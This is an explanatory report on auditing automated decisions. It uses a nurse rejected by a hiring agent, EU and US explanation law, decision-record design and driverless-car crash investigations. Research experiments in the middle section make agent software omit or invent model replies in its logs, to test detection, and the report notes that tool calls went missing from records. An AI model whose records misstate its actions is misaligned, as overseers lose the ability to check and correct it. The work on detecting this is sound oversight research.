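Participants at the hearing on 26 October disagreed about how to judge a review, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Some would judge it by its independence and quality, others by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Quality is the better test, since a careful reviewer will often find that the original decision was right. It is also harder to apply from outside, because a reviewer who confirms a decision after careful study sends the same letter as one who approves it without checking. To address this, Thornhill's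 comment proposes that reviewers record at the time what they considered.

The Act requires less than that. For at least three years, employers must keep records that demonstrate compliance. The Act's examples are version identifiers, lists of software changes and documents about fixes. An employer could keep all of those and still delete the register's answer about the nurse.

### Europe: an explanation of what the system actually did

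In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both public and private hospitals. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. If a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the organisation must at least let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

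The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her. The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The agency might be able to do this by telling her how far different data about her would have led to a different result, but handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

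For the nurse, that last suggestion is more useful than anything in the American rules, because it concerns what the system used. The hospital would have to test whether the agent would have let her through if her licence record had been different, and could not just copy a sentence from the rejection letter. The court's words "actually applied" also rule out a general description of how the agent is supposed to work, which might be accepted in California.

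The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. In California, the business itself decides what to leave out, and the applicant may find it hard to challenge a trade secret claim about information she has never seen.

Article 22 has weaknesses too. It applies only to decisions made solely by machine. The earlier SCHUFA ruling extended this to scores that nearly always decide the outcome, but a hospital could argue that the article does not apply because its recruiters often depart from the agent's advice. Article 22 also does not specify what the person who intervenes must know or examine. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act helps with the first weakness, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. It gives people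 a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But "role" is vague, as it is in Colorado, and an employer could describe the agent's role correctly without knowing what the agent had taken the nurse's licence status to be.

### What a successful appeal proves

If the nurse obtains a review and the reviewer finds her in the register, the employer may reverse its decision. The reversal would show that the rejection was wrong, but not what the agent believed the facts were when it acted.

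The Bayesian reasoning used for the rejection letter also applies to a reversal. Suppose a reviewer who sees a valid licence reverses a licence-based rejection with probability *p*. The reviewer checks the register, not the agent, so *p* is the same whether the agent had no record, an outdated record or a current record that it misread. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore *p*/*p* = 1, and the reversal doesn't help distinguish them. It is evidence against the fourth explanation, that the agent rejected her for some other reason, because a valid licence would then be less likely to change the reviewer's mind. If the probability of a reversal in that case is *q*, the reversal raises the odds of each licence explanation against the other reason by a factor of *p*/*q*.

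A failed appeal is just as ambiguous. The employer might uphold the rejection because the post has gone to someone else, even though the reviewer found that the licence was valid all along and the agent was wrong about it.

An appeal is often the only stage at which anyone adds facts that the system never had. The nurse can submit the register's dated history of her licence, which establishes what the agent should have found. A current printout would not be enough, because she might have let the licence lapse and renewed it after the rejection. With that history, an investigator can compare the licence's true status on the day of the decision with the look-up result that the employer stored, and see whether the record was missing or outdated. The applicant is often the person best placed to supply the true status.

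Appeals also reveal errors nobody was looking for. A reviewer who reverses several licence-related rejections of nurses in a month has good reason to suspect a fault in the register connection. This works only if someone counts the reversals and records the reason for each. The definitions of human review in California and Colorado do not require either.

A system's overturn rate can differ greatly from the share of its refusals that were wrong, because people who know that their file contains a mistake are more likely to appeal. Suppose that a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 of the refusals, an overturn rate of 80%. If *N* is the number of refusals, *a* the number of appeals and *r* the number of reversals, and the reviewers always judge correctly, the share of wrong refusals lies between *r*/*N* and (*r* + *N* − *a*)/*N*, which here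 is 8% to 98%. A reviewer could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the 900 people who did not appeal, some of whom may have received a notice too vague to tell them that anything was wrong.

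## Recording a decision when it is made

What the nurse can learn from an access request or an appeal depends on what the hospital stored while the agent handled her application. The law specifies little about what a record should contain, so it is easier to start with the checks an investigator will want to run and work out what information each one requires.

### What to store

A decision record is the information an operator stores about a single decision when the system makes it. For a language-model agent, a useful record has eight items.

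| Item | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the system received them | Compare them with what the applicant sent |
| Retrieved documents, with source and date | Compare them with the true facts on that day |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and other software | Establish which system decided, and run the same one again |
| Settings and random numbers | Tell the effect of a changed input from the effect of chance |
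| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | See whether the agent asked for the right record and what came back |
| Output, including any written reasoning | Compare the stated reason with the documents |
| Rule or threshold | Check whether the result follows from the facts the system held |
| The human's part | Check whether anyone reviewed the output, and what they looked at |

A record can easily contain the wrong version of the inputs. The hospital may have the nurse's application as a PDF, while the model received text that other software extracted from it. If the extraction dropped the page with her licence number, the PDF would look complete even though the model never received the number. A link to a retrieved web page is also little use once the page has changed, so the record needs a copy and the date on which the hospital obtained it.

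Version numbers have to cover more than the model, because outcomes can change when the model does not. For example, someone might change a threshold, or edit the agent's instructions from "reject applicants whose licence has expired" to "reject applicants whose licence expires within three months". Zhao advises operators to log identifiers for the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as approval steps, so that an auditor can match them against the documented versions.

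Random numbers matter because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software usually picks one at random. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how this can mislead someone who changes one step to measure its effect. The paper uses a four-step process in which one retrieval largely decides the outcome and an earlier step has no connection with it. When the steps after each change drew new random numbers, the retrieval and the unconnected step had exactly the same measured effect. Reusing the original numbers reduced the unconnected step's measured effect to zero. The method still fails in about one run in ten, when the retrieval's effect also comes out as zero. Hospitals that rent a model from a supplier often cannot see these numbers and can store only the settings they chose.

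Mahale also wants each step to be logged with the number of the step whose output it received. An investigator could then establish that the model received the register page before it wrote the rejection, but not that the page affected the rejection.

Operators tend to log the machine's steps and neglect those of the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests recording the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what should make them intervene and whom they should alert. In the nurse case, the record should also include whether the recruiter opened the register page. A click on "confirm" shows only that someone using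 the recruiter's account clicked, so Zhao would tie each approval to the exact action it covers, in this case the recommendation and the applicant it concerns.

### Two records of the same rejection

Suppose the hospital refreshes its copy of the register once a month, most recently on 25 March. The nurse's licence was due to expire on 31 March. She renewed it on 28 March and applied on 14 April. The table shows two logs the hospital might have kept.

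| Time | Thin log | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Application received | The application text sent to the model; versions of the model and instructions |
| 09:14:05 | Licence look-up: success | Asked for: her licence number. Source: hospital copy of the register, saved 25 March. Returned: "Registered nurse. Expires 31 March." |
| 09:14:09 | Decision: reject | "Reject: licence expired." Rule: licence must be valid on the day of application |
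| 10:30:00 | No entry | Recruiter accepted the recommendation without opening the register |

Every entry in the thin log is true, including the successful look-up, which did return a page. But the same three lines would appear if the agent had misread a current page or rejected her for another reason. With the full record, anyone who also has the register's dated history of her licence can immediately see the problem from the source line. An investigator could then give the agent the correct page, change nothing else, and see whether it still rejects her.

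### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mahale points out that these logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the developer after sale and by the operator in use. All three purposes concern the system as a whole. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A developer of hiring software could therefore argue that a log with little detail is enough.

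Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same period for operators. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so if the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital may have nothing to keep. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A nurse who applied in January and complained in August could therefore find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the record of her case, although the general description of the system would still exist.

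None of these logging duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with other high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. During the sixteen months between those dates, a hospital may owe the nurse an explanation even though the Act does not require it to keep the evidence for one.

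The same regulation may also weaken the right in Article 86, which covers decisions based on high-risk systems. The section that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, so a hospital could argue that no system counts yet. For high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. A private hospital that installs its agent next autumn and never significantly changes the design might never have to keep logs under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

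Technical standards could supply the missing detail but have not yet done so. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for a logging standard, but Mahale found that the request only tells them to cover the elements of Article 12, the article that lacks the detail. Work on two standards is well advanced. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and Zhao found it still at that stage in September. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. The draft is not public, so most developers cannot yet see what logging it would require.

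### Testing whether a record is good enough

An operator can test its records before anyone complains, using two measures proposed in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required fields kept for each recorded action. The nurse's thin log contains the look-up, so the look-up counts as covered. But an investigator might need five fields for it: the tool, the time, the query, the result, and the source with its date. The thin log has only the first two, so its fidelity for the look-up is 2/5 = 0.4, against 1 for the full record.

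A missing field can matter more than it does on average. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the record cannot show whether the system followed the rule, however many other events the system logged. If the hospital's policy required any rejection to be based on a register page less than a week old, the thin log could never show whether the agent complied, because it has no page dates.

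Their evidence about existing agent software is less direct. They report that a code scan of six well-known open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About two-thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. They argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure logging, and a program with a security hole can still keep a detailed log.

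In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents, and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model read the source code and quoted the lines behind each verdict, and a second model also found no such record in any of the frameworks.

Other researchers start from what the reader of a record needs to do. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes "reviewability", an earlier idea from Cobbe, Lee and Singh, as a method for deciding what to record at each stage of an automated process, from commissioning the system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them. This covers more than a record of one decision, which would help the nurse. Her record shows that the page was three weeks old, but a record from the commissioning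 stage could show who chose monthly updates and whether anyone had warned them that licences can change between updates.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh left the format of the records to later work, and Brandes proposes one for individual decisions. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it can be relied on for, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The questions are shortened here, with illustrative answers for the nurse.

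| Question | Answer in the nurse's record |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The agent: she has no valid licence |
| Why was this not already settled? | The page was a saved copy, and her status could have changed since |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her application and the page saved on 25 March |
| Who or what decided? | The recruiter, on the agent's recommendation |
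| Under which rule, and how applied? | Licence must be valid on the day of application; the agent compared the dates |
| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | Rejected, for this post only |
| What does the result not establish? | That she is unfit to practise |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | That the saved page matches the live register |
| Can someone work through it again? | Yes, from the saved page and the rule, apart from the recruiter's judgement |
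| How can she challenge it? | By sending the recruitment office a dated register entry |

The eighth answer would have helped her most, because anyone who had to write it down would have had a reason to look at the live register before rejecting her. The format is also more than many decisions need. Brandes says that an ordinary event log is enough where nothing was in doubt, which would normally be the case for a check against the live register.

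Software can check whether the ten answers are present, but not whether they are good. Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran them through a schema, a template that lists the fields a record must have. The schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had emptied fields, missing details for their subject area or parts that contradicted each other. Further checks caught these, but Brandes wrote both the checks and the defects, so that result is weak evidence about real records. A more informative test used a record that described a split vote as unanimous. It passed every check because nothing inside it was inconsistent.

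Brandes then applied the questions to real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content and submit those reasons to a public database. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for that. On a stricter reading, the figure was 24. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". None of the statements told the reader how to challenge the decision, though the law requires that information only in the version sent to the user. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding. A hospital could similarly fill a required "reason for rejection" field with "did not meet requirements".

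### Integrity and completeness

A record can have every field and still be wrong. Integrity means that nobody altered the stored entries, and completeness means that nothing that happened is missing. Operators can buy good protection for integrity. The standard tool is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function *H* that turns any text into a short fingerprint. When the software adds an entry *e*ᵢ, it computes

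*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

so each fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries. If someone later changes "expires 31 March" in the nurse's record, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do any of those after it. A person who controls the whole file could recompute them all. To prevent this, someone outside the organisation needs to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint.

None of this helps with an entry that the software never wrote. Suppose the agent looked the nurse up twice and received a current page first and the old copy second, but the software logged only the second look-up. The software would compute fingerprints only for the entries it had, and all the fingerprints would match.

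Dai and colleagues made the software that runs an agent write false records, to test whether they could be detected. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software's own hash chain detected none of the 28 falsehoods. A separate process had logged the traffic between the software and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28. This test was easy because the researchers knew what to look for. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparing logs before the runs and then altered one entry in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and flagged none of 84 untouched records.

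Records can also lose entries without anyone being dishonest. One widely used coding agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, the software rejected the request without logging it or the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. Reading the record carefully is no substitute for a second log. When Dai and colleagues gave people records with one altered entry, the majority verdict correctly flagged 37% of them, but also wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered records. One of the better language models detected 49% of the altered records, with 5% false alarms.

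Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem. Zhao explains that they look for missing transactions by starting from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and tracing them into the company's books. For the nurse, the obvious outside source is the licensing body. If the hospital claims that its agent queried the live register at 09:14 but the register's own log has no such query, the agent must have read something else.

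A second log can also miss errors, because it records only what passes through it. In one test, Dai and colleagues changed a failing result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the software's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. Only a log of the programs that had run revealed the change. If the hospital's connection to the register garbled the page on its way to the model, the supplier's log would contain the garbled version, and the investigator would need the register's own copy.

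It also matters who controls the second log, since a hospital that keeps both could change both. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model supplier's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. An operator that rents its model may therefore already have an independent record, as long as someone requests it before the supplier deletes it.

### Cost, privacy and behaviour

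Speed is a weak reason to keep a sparse log. Nian and colleagues report on a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. This typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a model takes one to thirty seconds to answer. Storage is a bigger burden. Dai and colleagues kept an outside log that took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they estimate that 1.08 times would be enough. Neither the delay nor the storage is a serious obstacle in hiring, where a decision involves a few pages of text. Keeping everything is harder in a car, because its cameras produce data continuously, and crash recorders store only a short period around an accident.

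Privacy is a stronger objection. A complete record of the nurse's application contains her address, her career and perhaps details about her health, and the hospital would be keeping it after turning her down. Zhao suggests that a second log contain only the fields needed to settle the question, with limits on who can see it and for how long. The register could log only the time, the licence number and a fingerprint of the page it sent. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about her career, but an investigator could use it to confirm that the page in the hospital's record is the one the register sent. The hospital's own record has to be fuller, but the hospital could restrict it to people who handle complaints and delete it once the time for bringing a claim has passed.

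Record-keeping also changes how people behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation called it positive. Others described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in more favourable categories or falsified entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. An auditor with fingerprints taken before the changes would have caught this, because the altered records would not have matched them.

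A fingerprint would not catch a recruiter who writes "checked the register" without having checked it, so the software should capture as much of the record as it can, including whether the recruiter opened the page. Reasons that people write themselves should at least date from the day of the decision. Brandes's checks flag any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. American courts similarly distrust reasons that an agency supplies only after someone has challenged its decision.

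## Recovering what driving systems perceived before accidents

Some driving systems produce much of a full record of each decision in normal operation, whereas a hospital has to choose to keep one. The driving systems do this because their planning software needs a running list of the objects around the car. After three accidents in the United States, investigators used this kind of data to work out how the software had interpreted the scene.

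### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

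The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It assigned goals to most classes of object, generally predicting, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then calculated the object's likely path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history. When the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

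| Seconds before impact | What the software classed her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and along the left lane |
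| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross. Two separate faults caused this. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. When it kept the same class, as it did 2.5 seconds before impact, it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

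The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency. Because Uber had been worried about false alarms, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

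The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how the wrong predictions affected the SUV's ability to stop. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, and the software's braking limit was 7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the woman, but it needed 19.3²/14, or about 27 metres, to stop. At 2.5 seconds, it was about 48 metres away and needed about 28 metres, or about 42 metres allowing for the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up. If the system had predicted her path correctly at 2.5 seconds, the SUV could have stopped in time without exceeding the software's limits.

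The object data show that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the system to respond. But the system assigned her the wrong class and path, and used that path in deciding not to slow down. Video alone would have misled an investigator, because she becomes visible in the forward-facing camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that the system had almost no time to react.

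The data reveal less about why the software misclassified her. The NTSB attributes the error to a design that did not consider people crossing outside crosswalks. But the same report describes how the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. So the design explains the missing goal better than the misclassification. Explaining that error would require examining the component that turned lidar readings into labels.

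### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why.

Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision, according to Cruise's summary. After the car struck her, its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car began pulling over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, which Cruise describes as a contributing factor.

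According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent's report found that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Cruise's recall notice, quoted by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, covered 950 vehicles and traced the problem to a "Collision Detection Subsystem". According to the notice, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

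An investigator who read only the object list from before the impact would have found no errors in it. The relevant state was an event label produced by a different component. A useful record therefore has to include every state that a later step relies on, as well as the object list.

Cruise's dealings with regulators show that a video can record what a car did without explaining why. The company had a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and its staff planned to play it at meetings the next day rather than describe the dragging themselves. Connection problems probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended the company's driverless permits, in part because it said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Even if the officials had seen the video clearly,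 they would have learned only that the car moved. The software's data contained the reason, which was that the software had falsely labeled the collision a "side impact".

### Key Largo, 2019

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs had to find the data before anyone could interpret it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay attentive. McGee had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was killed, and Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

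After a crash, a Tesla bundles its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Engineers can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems detected and commanded. The plaintiffs in one crash case asked for both starting in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and had no snapshot from the car.

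According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected because starting the computer could launch automatic updates that overwrite evidence. He worked instead from a forensic copy of its memory and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the data snapshot moments after the crash.

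Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) argues that the company hid the data deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence to conclude that. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

The same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) treats several facts as undisputed. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and showed a visual alert, without giving a cause.

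The hacker's video of the data shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, then planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that other data showed the radar detecting the parked car from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away.

Unlike the Uber software, the Tesla's software had labelled the pedestrian correctly, but it was unclear why the car did not brake or warn the driver. The parties disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking, and the plaintiffs' expert never concluded that the brakes should have engaged. The snapshot therefore established what information the system had, but only partly established which information it used.

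Both sides also welcomed the video. Tesla's lawyer said it showed that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims can be true, because the data show how the car behaved, while the jury had to decide what a safe car should have done.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company was ordered to pay about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In September the plaintiffs urged the appeals court to keep the verdict (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused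 the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### Who holds the data

In all three cases, the company whose product was under investigation held the data first. It usually also had the software and expertise needed to interpret them.

Days after the Tempe crash, Fortune (2018) reported that the NTSB was relying on Uber for data on how the car had been operating. Uber later gave investigators a comprehensive dataset, and it played back the sensor readings at their request. The investigators built the timeline themselves, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff for self-driving as one of the three members of the group that studied the system.

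Investigators could check Uber's record of the car's motion against data from the Volvo's factory-installed modules, and the two matched. Those modules did not record object classifications, so the most important part of the timeline rested on Uber's data alone. One reason to trust that data is that it was so damaging to Uber. A company altering its records would be unlikely to invent a system that repeatedly changed its classification of a woman in the road.

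The Cruise findings deserve more caution. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. The public version of Exponent's technical analysis also omits confidential business information, which makes its conclusions harder for an outside engineer to check. Like Uber's data, though, the analysis shows faults in the client's own software.

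The Tesla plaintiffs did better because they had the physical computer. According to Electrek, their forensic engineer recovered the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a fingerprint of the file. With these, the plaintiffs could demand a specific file and check that it was the one the car had sent. This may no longer be possible. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the same data after a similar crash today.

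Three steps would reduce investigators' dependence on the manufacturer. Investigators could copy a car's memory before anyone switches the computer on. When a car sends a crash file to the manufacturer, it could also send a fingerprint of the file to a regulator. Manufacturers could also publish the file format, so that outside experts could read the file without hacking skills.

### What recorders store

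Regulators could instead require a recorder, but the usual crash recorder does not capture what driving software perceived. The Volvo's factory modules covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and stored information such as the car's motion, including its speed, and whether its airbags had deployed. They did not record how any software had classified the woman.

Even before the Tempe crash, the NTSB had asked for data from vehicles with automated systems to be "readily available", according to Fortune. NHTSA replied in February 2018 that it was working with industry groups on a standard and would rely on voluntary guidance until one existed.

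UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver, requires a dedicated data storage system to log events such as switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and serious failures. These entries establish who was in control at a given moment, which is important for liability. They do not include the objects the software detected. A log like this from the Tempe crash would have shown that the system was on until the operator took the wheel, but not how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed between vehicle, other and bicycle.

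Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box" comes closer to what an investigator needs. They argued in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Investigators could then find out why the robot acted as it did, as well as what it did. Such a record would have included Uber's object list and Cruise's "side impact" label. Designers would still have to decide which internal states are relevant, which is much easier for some systems than for others.

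### When there is no list to read

Investigators could reconstruct what the Uber system perceived because programmers had given each entry in the list a fixed meaning. The label "bicycle" meant the same thing when one component wrote it, when the planner acted on it and when an investigator read it months later. The planner used those entries to choose a path, so a log of them was also good evidence of what influenced the driving.

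Some newer driving systems replace this chain with one neural network that takes in camera images and produces steering and braking commands. A recorder can store the images, the commands and every activation in between. But the activations are unlabelled, as in a language model, and the network may spread information about a pedestrian over many thousands of them, so even a complete recording would not directly show what the network perceived.

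A manufacturer can train such a network to also output a list of objects, for example to show on the dashboard. The list helps an investigator, who would still have to check that the driving commands depend on the same information. If the list comes from a separate branch of the network, it could include a pedestrian who has no effect on the steering, or omit one the car brakes for.

If a single network had driven the car in Tempe and kept no such list, an investigator would have had only the sensor data and a record that the car did not brake. The investigator could not have told from these whether the network failed to detect the woman or detected her and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. The two faults need different repairs, and a developer who guessed wrong could return the car to the road with the fault still present.

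## Re-running a past decision and proving which model made it

An investigator can re-run a neural network on its original inputs, even if the network keeps no readable list of what it detected. This is most useful for systems like the agent that rejected the nurse, whose log may record its inputs and outputs but little of what happened in between.

### The procedure

To re-run the nurse's rejection, an investigator would:

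1. Load the version of the language model that the agent used that day, with the same surrounding software.
2. Restore the hospital's instructions to the agent and its settings, including any stored random numbers.
3. Give the model the application text exactly as it originally received it.
4. Intercept the licence look-up and return the stored page in place of the register's current answer.
5. Compare the new decision, stated reason and full text with the recorded ones.

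The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the agent queries the live register, it may find a renewal that was not listed on the day of the decision, and accept her. The investigator would then be testing how the agent treats a renewed licence instead of re-running the original decision. Intercepting the agent's tool calls also stops it from sending her a second rejection letter.

An exact match proves more when the text is longer. If the agent wrote three paragraphs about the nurse and the re-run reproduces them word for word, the investigator almost certainly has the right model, instructions and page. If the agent wrote only "Reject: licence expired", many other models and pages could have led to the same words.

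### Why the same request can give a different answer

If the hospital rents its model, only the supplier can load the old version. Once the supplier retires that version, the investigator cannot run it, even if the hospital recorded the version number.

A supplier can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks. The bug systematically blocked the most likely next words, and the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. Anyone who re-ran a decision after the repair would have tested a different system under the same name.

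Re-running a decision is also difficult because the software usually picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random, according to the model's probabilities. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text.

In practice it does not, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums among many processing units, and how they split them depends on the batch size, which is the number of customers' requests they are handling at once. The order of addition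 in the nurse's case could therefore have depended on how busy the supplier's servers were that morning. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

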